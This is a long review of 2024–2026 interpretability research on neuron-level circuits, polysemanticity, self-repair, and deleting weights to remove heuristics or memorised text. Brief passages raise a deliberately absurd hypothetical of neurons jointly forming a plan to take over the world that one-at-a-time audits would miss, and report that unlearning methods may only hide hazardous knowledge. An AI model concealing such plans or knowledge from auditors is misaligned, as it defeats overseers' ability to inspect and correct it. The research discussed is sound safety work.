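Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which concepts have to share neurons. Many researchers therefore switched from studying neurons to training sparse autoencoders, additional networks that represent a layer's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a long learned list. If each feature stood for one concept, deleting features might damage unrelated abilities less than deleting neurons does.

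Li and Subramani found little sign of this in Gemma 2 2B. The specificity gap was 28.3 per cent of the model's normal accuracy for circuits made of learned features and 29.7 per cent for circuits made of neurons. The feature circuits were only slightly more consistent. They call the result preliminary because it covers one model.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, think neurons had seemed worse than learned features partly because researchers measured them in the wrong place. Earlier comparisons used the coordinates of an MLP layer's output, which mixes the contributions of the layer's neurons. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing and needed circuits about a hundredth of the size.

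They tested this on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Given "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model should assign a higher logit to "have" than to "has". They measured the difference between the two logits. A good circuit had to be faithful by this measure, and the difference had to disappear when they set the circuit's activations to their averages. With RelP as the attribution method, about 200 neurons met both criteria almost perfectly, so a circuit of neurons could be as small as one of learned features.

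The 200 neurons are only part of the model's ability to make verbs agree. All the prompts followed a few templates, so the averaged parts still supplied everything the sentences had in common, including the need for a verb. The circuit only had to carry the information that separates "have" from "has".

Neurons have a practical advantage too, because they are parts of the model itself. A sparse autoencoder only approximates the layer's activity, and what it leaves out may matter. In another experiment, Arora and colleagues found small sets of neurons for the intermediate steps of a question about state capitals, such as the step from a city to its state. They could change the model's answer by changing the activity of those neurons.

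### How many jobs a neuron has

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for superposition. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company, and had co-written some of the papers that popularized superposition. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary mixture. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped outline. It also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

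Cammarata's main estimate for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B. Neurons in such models can have positive or negative activations, and the audits counted each sign separately, as a "pole". Roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, often with small related offshoots, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures come from what the essay calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron comes to detect additional, related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Anyone who saw only the last stage might think the neuron detected two unrelated patterns.

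The estimate depends heavily on whether the auditor counts weak activations. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, so counting the weak responses makes it look less specialized. Cammarata acknowledges this and calls the percentage a rough pointer.

A similar problem affects comparisons with earlier results. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 XL interpretable. The blogger thezvi points out in *I Can See Everything* that the rise from 1.7 to 90 per cent is not a like-for-like comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives Cammarata's new figure for GPT-2 XL as about 70 per cent, from a random sample of 500 neurons. That is still a very large increase for the same model, but the tools and the standard for judging that a neuron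 has a single meaning also changed.

Auditing each pole separately makes neurons look more specialized than they are for the purpose of removal. Deleting a neuron's output weights removes both its positive and negative poles. If the two poles have different functions, the deletion removes both functions, even though the audit counts each pole as having only one.

### Descriptions that predict activity

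*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), which Cammarata co-wrote, is the technical companion to the essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small MLP networks, or "experts".

Zeroing the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations at each step raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9 per cent. A neuron that is nearly inactive on one token may be among the most active on the next, so this result does not mean that an engineer could delete 92.2 per cent of the neurons.

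The researchers next traced which parts of the model drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped these circuits into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons, and the researchers tested whether these predict what the neurons do. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing a removed neuron with this simulated activity repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could have repaired.

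The simulation is the harder test because the description has to predict how strongly the neuron responds to each word. A description such as "mentions of Colorado" easily separates relevant passages from random text, since most text has nothing to do with Colorado. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, and their best descriptions apply to strong activations.

Their sparsity figure comes from one model, and sparsity varies between models. A group posting as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Qwen3 family, the number rose from about 31,000 to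 187,000. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons, but a full account of how one of them handles a single token has to cover more neurons.

The same post points out that Tigges and colleagues left one always-on expert in their model untouched. With that expert counted, the model kept about 18 per cent of its active neurons, not 7.8 per cent.

### Nanda's objections

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and led the study of modular addition, found Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK, he thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

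Clearer terms would settle part of this disagreement. *Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity* lists five standards that researchers use to judge whether a unit has one meaning. The unit may respond to a coherent set of inputs, reliably detect one concept, fit a short description, play one causal role, or be hard to split into smaller units. A neuron can meet one standard and fail another. For example, we can understand how the neuron for "iy" and "do it yourself" developed, but its inputs are not uniform.

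Small models also provide clearer counterexamples. *DUNE* (2026) describes three neurons in Gemma 3 270M. One responds to both web styling and conversational prose, another to passages about chemistry, biology and software, and a third to mathematical notation and everyday prose. Its method splits each neuron into about 20 subunits, which respond to narrower patterns such as sports scores or cell biology. These cases do not refute Cammarata's claim, which is mainly about larger models, but they show that it can't be assumed to hold in every network.

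Nanda's other objection matters more for safety. Even researchers who understand much of what a neuron does can hardly guarantee that they understand all of it. Hindustan Times gives a deliberately absurd example, in which a neuron for pointed objects becomes part of a plan to take over the world whenever it is active together with a representation of socks. The neuron and the sock representation would each have an accurate and innocent description, so an auditor who inspected neurons one at a time would miss the danger in their combination. An engineer who found it could not delete the pointed-object neuron without also losing its ordinary use.

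### Facts spread over readable neurons

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) describes neurons by what they add to the model's running state rather than by what activates them. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron in layer 28 is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic judging by those inputs, but it adds the name "John" in both cases, because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention the name.

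Researchers found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the network. This counts against the view that every layer needs its own dictionary.

The 1 per cent figure and Cammarata's 2 to 4 per cent measure different things. Shone and Dunlap counted unrelated concepts in what a neuron adds on a given occasion, while Cammarata estimated how many poles lack an explanation. A neuron could add unrelated concepts on different occasions and still pass Shone and Dunlap's test, as long as it never added them together.

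Shone and Dunlap also switched off neurons to see what it takes to make a model get a fact wrong, and they usually had to change many. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread over the network but still readable. Similarly, Llama3-8B usually still got sums right after losing one heuristic.

A fact stored this way could be hard to delete even though every neuron involved is easy to describe. Removing one neuron leaves the others, which may each help with other facts about the same person or place. In the companion post on safety applications, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

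### Readable neurons and separable capabilities

The audits of 2026 give good reason to think that many neurons are readable, meaning that researchers can say accurately what each one responds to or what it adds. They provide much less evidence about whether a capability is separable, meaning that an engineer can delete it and leave the model's other abilities intact. Separability depends on how the rest of the network uses each neuron.

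The "John" neuron is easy to interpret, but deleting it would weaken the model's support for that name in two unrelated facts. The neurons for odd and even sums in Llama-3.1-8B are also easy to interpret, but Feucht and colleagues found that they affect answers to questions about months too. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) cites neurons that regulate the confidence of the model's predictions, a clear function that almost any task could depend on.

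A capability can also be separable when researchers can't interpret its parts. If a few thousand neurons with no recognisable pattern served only addition, an engineer could find them by ablation and remove them together. Nikankin and colleagues could not label 9 per cent of the important arithmetic neurons in Llama3-8B, but that alone does not show whether those neurons have uses outside arithmetic.

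Readable neurons are still useful for monitoring and steering. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add, and found that these generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. They could also steer a model's behaviour with neurons about as well as with trained methods. A neuron's other uses don't matter much for monitoring, which only requires recognising its activity, but they determine how much deleting the neuron would damage the model's other abilities.

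The best evidence for separability in language models is still the gap of 27 to 29 points that Li and Subramani found for neurons, but it concerns whole tasks. Removing a heuristic requires separating mechanisms within a task. If a model judges lengths partly by which side has the larger unit, for example, an engineer wants to delete that rule without losing the model's ability to compare lengths. A test of this would have to compare problems within one task where the heuristic gives the wrong answer with problems where the model relies on it to get the right one.

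## Why overlapping heuristics would make removal costly

Suppose an engineer deletes a model's rule that the length with the larger unit is the longer one. The rule gives the right answer for 110 cm and 1.2 m but the wrong one for 130 cm and 1.2 m, so the effect of deleting it depends on what the model uses instead. If the model also contains a sound method for converting units, and the rule had been overriding it, the model will get better at comparing lengths. If the model contains nothing better, it will also lose the right answers that the rule gave.

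A heuristic is part of a capability if it supplies right answers the model couldn't otherwise reach, but it interferes with the capability if it overrides a sounder mechanism. To tell which it does, we can compare the model's accuracy with and without the heuristic on the cases where the heuristic decides the answer. If the heuristic gets a share *q* of those cases right and the model would get a share *p* right without it, deleting it changes accuracy on them by *p* − *q*. Suppose the unit rule is right 90 per cent of the time. If the model would otherwise guess between two lengths, deleting the rule lowers accuracy by 40 percentage points. If the model would otherwise use a conversion method that is right 97 per cent of the time, deleting the rule raises accuracy by 7 points.

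*Failure by Interference* traced errors with parentheses to faulty mechanisms, which were rivals. The heuristics Llama3-8B uses for arithmetic seem to be mostly constituents, because when Nikankin and colleagues switched them off, accuracy fell on the sums they applied to. A heuristic can also be a constituent on some inputs and a rival on others. For example, the rule that identifies a fish by the angler's fingers works very well on anglers' photographs but is useless on photographs taken underwater.

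The proposal to delete shallow heuristics and keep the model's competence assumes that the heuristics compete with that competence. There are three reasons to expect drawbacks from deletion even when the behaviour being removed is plainly unwanted. Many parts of the model may support the behaviour (redundancy), the same parts may also support wanted behaviour (sharing), and the heuristic may be right in other situations (context). Deletion experiments could refute this theory.

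### Counting votes

The numbers in this example are invented. Each heuristic that favours an answer casts a vote, which adds 0.5 to the answer's logit. The model gives the answer if its votes add up to at least 4.0, so an answer needs eight votes. (In a real model, the threshold would be the score of the best competing answer.)

An unwanted answer with 20 votes scores 10.0. After the engineer removes 12 votes, it scores 4.0 and still appears. Removing the thirteenth lowers the score to 3.5, and the answer no longer appears. An engineer who tested the model after every removal would see no change 12 times in a row. Redundancy does harm only indirectly, by forcing the engineer to remove more parts, and each removal may damage something else.

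Suppose four of the 13 removed votes also support a wanted answer. If that answer started with 20 votes, it keeps 16, scores 8.0 and survives, but if it started with 10, it keeps six, scores 3.0 and fails. Any wanted answer that loses four votes will fail if it started with fewer than 12, so the abilities with the fewest votes fail first. If people also use those abilities least, a test on common tasks could miss the damage.

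If there is no overlap, the engineer can remove any of the unwanted answer's votes without affecting the wanted answers. With full overlap, a wanted answer depends on the same 20 votes as the unwanted one, so both fall to 3.5 whichever 13 votes the engineer removes.

Between these extremes, the loss depends on which votes the engineer removes. The engineer left seven of the unwanted answer's votes in place. If four of those have no other use, the engineer could have removed them instead of the four shared ones and lost nothing. Some loss is unavoidable only when fewer than 13 of the 20 votes have no wanted use. That may be rare if there is only one wanted answer to protect, but a language model has a vast number of them. Sparing a vote that supports one may mean removing a vote that supports another.

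### The trade-off curve

An unwanted behaviour usually appears on many prompts, with more support on some than on others. To extend the example, suppose that support for both unwanted and wanted answers is spread evenly from 8 to 27 votes. Each deletion takes one vote from every unwanted answer, and also one from every wanted answer if the deleted part is shared. The table shows the results as percentages.

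| Parts deleted | Unwanted answers stopped | Wanted answers lost: no overlap | A quarter shared, deleted evenly | A quarter shared, deleted last | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| 8 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| 12 | 60 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 60 |
| 16 | 80 | 0 | 20 | 5 | 80 |
| 20 | 100 | 0 | 25 | 25 | 100 |

If we plot capability lost against safety gained, the line is flat when there is no overlap and diagonal when the overlap is complete. If the engineer can identify the shared parts and removes them last, the line stays flat until three quarters of the unwanted answers have stopped, then rises as steeply as the diagonal. An engineer who stopped at the three-quarters point could truthfully report a large gain in safety with no loss of capability, but that result would not predict how much capability would be lost in stopping the remaining answers.

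The curve assumes that votes are equal and simply add up. Real parts differ in strength and affect one another, so a real curve could have jumps. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) reports that some behaviours depend heavily on a single feature, so a real curve could also start much more favourably.

### How overlap arises

A model may share parts between two tasks because both need the same intermediate result, but sharing can also be an accident of training. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, trained small networks to judge whether the number of 1s in certain positions of a string is odd or even. Extra digits at the front of the string indicated which positions to count. The networks learned two groups of tasks that depended on different positions, so neither group needed information from the positions the other used.

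The researchers tried to keep the hardest task in one group and remove its counterpart in the other. They deleted the neurons that mattered least to the wanted task, then briefly retrained the network on that task. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving the wanted task, they could often recover some performance on the unwanted one. In other networks, the same procedure reliably removed the unwanted task. The outcome depended on the network's width and its random starting point, so two models with the same abilities may differ in how easily an engineer can separate those abilities.

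Further training also reduced the overlap. Michaud and colleagues continued training the networks on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together. They could then delete more neurons without harming the wanted task, and could not recover the unwanted task at any level of deletion. Separating two abilities may therefore require further training before deletion, and the engineer has to know which abilities to keep.

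The same paper reports a less encouraging result for Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model that the researchers wanted to specialise in Python code. They deleted the neurons with the lowest estimated importance for Python and retrained the model. It did no better than a model that had lost random neurons and received the same retraining. They think this suggests that the network has no distinct set of Python neurons, or at least none that their estimates could find. But retraining may have erased an initial difference between the two models, and the researchers did not measure how much ability the model lost outside Python.

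### Same neurons, different settings

Two behaviours can also conflict because they need the same neurons at different levels of activity. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the "alignment tax", the loss of helpfulness that can follow when developers train a model to avoid harmful answers. They trained some versions of three open models on examples of harmless behaviour and others on examples of helpful behaviour, and identified the neurons whose activity changed most. The neurons for harmlessness and helpfulness overlapped heavily, while those for reasoning and information extraction were mostly different.

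They then copied the activity of about 15,000 shared neurons from one version to the other as the model wrote its answers. In Llama2-7B, copying activity from the helpful version to the harmless one raised the harmless version's helpfulness score by 9.3 points but also its harm score by 9.7. Copying in the other direction lowered the harm score by 12.9 and the helpfulness score by 3.5. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B showed the same pattern, with changes of different sizes.

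If both behaviours depend on these neurons, deleting them to stop one would probably damage the other. But the training method may exaggerate this conflict, because it could only turn existing neurons up or down, which left few other ways to make a model safer or more helpful. Chen and colleagues acknowledge they do not know how training all the weights would change the result. A model trained for both aims at once might also learn to set the shared neurons differently for harmful and harmless requests.

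A single rule is also hard to remove selectively when it is right in some contexts and wrong in others. To switch off the larger-unit rule only when it is wrong, an engineer must first recognise those cases. With 130 cm and 1.2 m, this requires working out that 130 cm is longer, which is the ability the model lacks. A selective edit is easier when the bad cases can be identified by a simpler sign. For instance, if a model will only ever see underwater photographs, an engineer could remove the finger rule without judging each picture.

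### Self-repair

In real models, unlike in the voting example, the remaining parts often change to compensate when an engineer removes some, as GPT-2 small's backup heads do. Researchers call this self-repair. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied it in a language model with 7 billion weights, using 1,209 prompts about facts. They measured how much each layer directly added to the logit of the model's preferred answer, and how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output from another prompt. Without self-repair, the fall should be at least as large as the layer's direct contribution, because the replacement can also disrupt later layers. The fall was smaller for most prompts and layers.

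In one example, they ablated the attention part of layer 18, and the attention part of layer 20 contributed more. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less. The effect was strongest in the middle layers, where these changes together restored about 70 per cent of the lost score. If later layers restored 70 per cent of every loss in the voting example, removing 13 votes would lower the unwanted answer's score from 10.0 to 8.05 instead of 3.5.

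Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect for single attention heads on ordinary text:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct share

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. In experiments, self-repair occurred in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit even rose after the ablation.

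Some of this self-repair is a side effect of the model's arithmetic. Before computing logits, a model divides the running state by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the state smaller, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30 per cent of self-repair. They also found neurons that cancel part of what an earlier head adds. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the score falls by 0.3 instead of 1.0. When GPT-2 small has to choose between two names, two attention heads that work this way account for 39 per cent of self-repair, according to *Copy Suppression* (2023).

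### Counterweights and dormant backups

A newer account explains much more of self-repair by cancellation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7 to 9 billion weights whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried 53 to 57 per cent of the verdict. The researchers changed the activity of these neurons in steps and measured how later parts of the network responded. Most followed a straight line:

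contribution to the right verdict = own + *γλ*

Here *λ* is 1 when the core neurons behave normally, 0 when they no longer distinguish true from false, and −1 when they indicate the opposite verdict. "Own" is what the later part contributes independently of the core, and *γ* is how strongly it responds to the core. If own is 0.5 and *γ* is −1.5 (invented values), the part normally lowers the right verdict's score by 1.0. When the core signal disappears (*λ* = 0), the part raises that score by 0.5. In an ablation test, the part would appear to compensate for the loss, although the rule it follows would not have changed.

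Of the 81 later parts that the core could affect, 68 had a clear slope, and 52 of those had a negative *γ*, making them such counterweights. Lines fitted to three settings of the core also predicted the response at settings in between. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair has a single explanation, but this conclusion goes further than their evidence. They studied one task, at one token, and picked parts whose outputs favour or suppress words about truth. In GPT-2 small, three of the ten testable attention heads did not fit the line.

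Someone looking for rival heuristics to delete could easily mistake a counterweight for one. It pushes against the right answer in the intact model, so it looks harmful, and its usefulness shows only when the main signal is weak.

A backup that is inactive in the intact model is even harder to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, returned to the name task in GPT-2 small, where the right name normally leads the wrong one by 2.57 logits. Ablating the three main heads that copy the name changed this lead by only 0.28. Ablating eight known backup heads along with them did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in any test that examines parts one by one in the intact model.

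Gong and colleagues measure each head's effect twice, with the main heads in place and with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In a random pair of one backup head and one other head, this method ranked the backup higher 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the figure was only 40 per cent, so the ranking depends on which heads are missing and not just on general disruption. The method requires knowing the main heads in advance.

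An engineer who relies on tests of single parts may therefore delete too little to stop the behaviour. Self-repair also protects wanted abilities, which can make a deletion look less harmful than it was. If a wanted ability now depends on its backups, the next deletion may do far more harm than the engineer would expect from tests on the original model.

### If heuristics are all there is

The theory so far allows for a sound mechanism beneath the heuristics. *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum used by many AI safety researchers, proposes a stronger view called the "heuristics hypothesis". Its first part is that a bag of heuristics is a useful model of everything a neural network computes, including any search or planning. Its second part, which the author holds less confidently, is that learning more heuristics and ways to combine them is enough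 to reach human-level AI and beyond.

If this is right, deleting every heuristic would leave the model with no competence. But the post defines "heuristic" more broadly than studies of arithmetic do, as any simple, local function learned from the training data, such as a lookup or a logical AND. Later layers can build on the output of these functions, so even the clock method for addition is a collection of heuristics by this definition.

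The author concedes that some versions of the hypothesis are unfalsifiable, since a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any computation, but replies that the hypothesis also predicts that people can understand networks by breaking them down into heuristics. That prediction is testable, but it does not follow from the claim that networks are made of heuristics. Each logic gate in a computer chip is easy to understand, yet nobody can work out what a program does by reading a list of billions of gates. The author also warns that simple heuristics will be overrepresented in the evidence because they are the easiest mechanisms for researchers to find (a streetlight effect).

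The hypothesis also does not predict how much removing a heuristic would damage other abilities, because it does not specify how many behaviours each heuristic supports. Michaud and colleagues argue that if a model's general ability comes from many task-specific circuits, it should in principle be possible to transfer only the relevant ones to a smaller, specialised model. If it comes from one unified algorithm, a specialised model as strong as the general one may be much harder to make. By that reasoning, a bag of heuristics with little overlap would be the easiest kind of model to edit.

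## Deleting weights that store memorised text

To measure how much a deletion harms a model's other abilities, researchers need an unwanted behaviour they can identify with certainty. Reciting training text word for word is a good choice because the output either matches the original or it doesn't. Developers also have reasons to remove it, such as copyright and privacy. Goodfire's *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature* quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who has the more ambitious aim of removing some of a model's knowledge while keeping its "cognitive core".

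Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, deleted parts of the weights of OLMo-2 7B, an open language model, to stop it reciting memorised text. Their method deletes the parts that matter least to the model's predictions on average, which include much of what recitation depends on. It doesn't need a list of passages to forget. They then tested the edited model on logic, facts and arithmetic.

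### Curvature and rarely used weights

In a trained model, a small change to the weights usually raises the loss, and curvature measures how sharply. If an engineer moves the weights a small distance *ε* in some direction (a fixed combination of changes to many weights), then

rise in loss ≈ ½ × *κ* × *ε*²

where *κ* is the curvature in that direction. With *ε* = 0.1, a curvature of 10 raises the loss by 0.05, and a curvature of 0.1 raises it by only 0.0005.

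Earlier studies had found high curvature for single memorised examples, since reciting a passage exactly depends on precise weights. Averaging over many inputs reverses this. In an invented example, one direction has a curvature of 100 for one memorised passage and 0 for 9,999 other texts, while another has a curvature of 1 for all 10,000. The averages are 0.01 and 1, so the direction the passage depends on looks a hundred times flatter. Different passages depend on different directions, so all of these directions look flat on average, while those that many inputs share have high curvature.

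Computing the exact curvature of a large weight matrix would take far too much memory, so Merullo and colleagues used an approximation called K-FAC. They ran about 20 million tokens through the model and calculated two averages for each matrix **W**:

**A** = average of **aa**ᵀ  **G** = average of **gg**ᵀ

Here **a** is the vector that enters the matrix, and **g** is the gradient at its output, which indicates how the loss would change if the output changed. Each average has a set of perpendicular axes, its eigenvectors. For **A**, these are input directions **v**ⱼ, each with a number *μ*ⱼ that is large if inputs are strong in that direction. For **G**, they are output directions **u**ᵢ, each with a number *λ*ᵢ that is large if the loss is sensitive to that direction. The matrix can then be written as a sum:

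**W** = Σ *C*ᵢⱼ **u**ᵢ**v**ⱼᵀ, where *C*ᵢⱼ = **u**ᵢᵀ**Wv**ⱼ

Each term reads the input along **v**ⱼ and writes to the output along **u**ᵢ, with strength *C*ᵢⱼ. Its estimated curvature is

*Π*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ᵢ × *μ*ⱼ

The edit ranks the terms by *Π*ᵢⱼ, keeps the largest until they account for a chosen share *ρ* of the total, and sets the strength of the rest to zero. For example, if the *λ* values are 3 and 1 and the *μ* values are 4 and 1, the four terms have curvatures of 12, 4, 3 and 1, for a total of 20. With *ρ* = 0.6, the edit keeps only the first term and deletes the other three.

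In OLMo-2 7B, the researchers set *ρ* to 0.6 and edited two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23, 24 and 25. They chose these settings by trying many combinations on passages they knew the model had memorised, so the method still needed some labelled examples.

### What the edit removed

In the main test, the model received 64 tokens of a memorised passage and had to produce the next 48 exactly. A second test used the last eight tokens of historical quotations, which were not used to choose the settings. Merullo and colleagues compared their edit with two others. BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off so that the model fails on a list of memorised passages but still handles ordinary text. The other edit uses singular value decomposition (SVD) to split each matrix into terms ranked by size, then deletes the smallest.

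| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Passages recited (per cent) | Unseen quotations recited (per cent) | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.9 | 99.9 | 19.04 |
| Curvature edit | 3.4 | 16.1 | 22.84 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0 | 60.0 | 23.59 |
| SVD | 3.0 | 17.5 | 22.49 |

A perplexity of 19 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 19 equally likely ones. The curvature edit raised perplexity by a fifth, so it also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. SVD did about as well as the curvature edit here without using any data. In the 1-billion-weight version of the model, however, it left more quotations intact (39.6 per cent, compared with 27.7 per cent for the curvature edit).

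Exact matching is a strict standard, because one wrong token in 48 counts as a failure. If every token had an independent 93 per cent chance of being right, the model would reproduce only 3 per cent of the passages exactly. But when the researchers also counted near-copies, the shares rose only to 8.8 per cent for passages and 23.8 per cent for quotations, so most outputs really did differ from the original. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have erased the text, and they expect that further training could bring some of it back.

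### The cost by task

The edited model kept very different shares of its original accuracy on different kinds of task:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 |
| Questions with a source text supplied (open-book) | 93–99 |
| Questions about facts from memory (closed-book) | 74–86 |
| Mathematics | 66–74 |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16 |

The edit reduced accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 67.5 to 44.7 per cent. In one problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Both versions of the model correctly worked out 80 and 160 and then wrote the same final sum, 20 + 80 + 160. The original model correctly answered 260, but the edited one got the addition wrong and answered 220.

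Some losses were worse than they appear in the table. Accuracy on a test of multistep arithmetic fell from 29.2 to 11.6 per cent, which is only 40 per cent of the original score. Accuracy at counting objects fell from 62.4 to 39.6 per cent. In a harder set of exam questions, the mathematics score fell by a third while the computer science score stayed the same.

There is some reason to doubt the apparent gains in logic. Accuracy on true-or-false expressions rose from 76.4 to 81.2 per cent, and the paper gives "False or not (True) and False" as an example. The edited model correctly answered "False", but only because its two mistakes happened not to change the answer. It grouped the terms in the wrong order, then evaluated "False or not (True)" as true.

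BalancedSubnet damaged arithmetic and factual recall much less than the curvature edit did. It kept GSM8K accuracy at 61.0 per cent. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, it scored 76.6 per cent, compared with 78.0 for the original model and 64.8 for the curvature edit. An engineer with a list of passages to remove can therefore preserve more of the model's other abilities, but most of the memorised text that isn't on the list will remain. The edited model also often produced nonsense when given the start of a memorised passage, and its accuracy at sorting words fell from 13.6 to 0.4 per cent.

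### Why arithmetic suffers

Merullo and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of arithmetic. The model may have memorised individual sums, or it may calculate them using directions that few other tasks use. Goodfire compares the model's arithmetic with the way people rely on memorised multiplication tables, and suggests that the model works out a sum such as 30 + 60 with some of the same parts it uses for memorised text.

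The researchers found that overlap when they measured how strongly different inputs activate the flat directions. But the directions are only partly specific to memorised text. In layer 22, for example, the flatter half of the directions responded 23 per cent more strongly to memorised passages than to other text, while the 10 per cent with the highest curvature responded 26 per cent more strongly to other text. Ordinary text also activates the flat directions, so deleting them was bound to affect more than recitation.

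The second explanation seems more likely, because it requires only that sums are uncommon in the text used to measure curvature. A mechanism used only for addition would then look flat on average, even if it added every pair of numbers correctly. The results for facts also suggest that frequency matters. Accuracy on common relations, such as a country and its largest city, changed by only a few points, but accuracy on companies and their chief executives fell by 78 per cent of its original level.

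The paper warns that flat directions could contain "precise and sophisticated structure", like the number helix of Kantamneni and Tegmark, rather than memorised answers or the narrow heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* describes the circular addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B as a general-purpose module. OLMo-2 may not have the same module, but the example is a reason not to assume that a rarely used part of a model is crude.

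An experiment could help separate the explanations. Researchers could choose half of all two-digit sums, measure curvature on text that contains many examples of them, make the same edit, and test the model on the other half. If the model has a general method for addition, the examples should protect that method from the edit, and the model should still solve the sums that weren't in the text. If it stores each sum separately, it should still solve only the sums that were.

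### When removing memories helps

The same edit improved an image classifier. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on photographs, 10 per cent of which had random wrong labels. After the edit, the model gave the memorised wrong label to 3.5 per cent of those photographs, down from 81.6, and the correct label to 66.5 per cent, up from 10.5. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0 to 71.7 per cent. The model also had a sound mechanism for classifying photographs, which could determine its output once the memorised labels no longer interfered. But a model that loses the name of a company's chief executive can't work it out from general principles.

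Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, found that whether memorisation can be cleanly separated from general ability depends on the layer. They trained a small image classifier on ordinary photographs and 500 images of random noise with random labels, and computed the curvature within each layer exactly. When they kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, the classifier was almost as accurate as before on photographs but recognised fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images. In the last layer, accuracy on both rose together as they kept more directions, so no cut separated the two.

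In the experiments with mislabelled photographs, the separation was clearer when Bernstein and colleagues measured curvature only on correctly labelled examples, but someone editing a real model might not know which examples those are. The researchers' mathematical analysis also shows that a useful but weak feature can become mixed with the noise, so that removing the noise removes the feature too.

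They point out that this kind of editing can't delete chosen items. When they instead removed the nine directions that mattered most to a single noise image, accuracy on the noise images as a group fell from 100 to 75.6 per cent. Memorised items can therefore share weights even when they have nothing in common.

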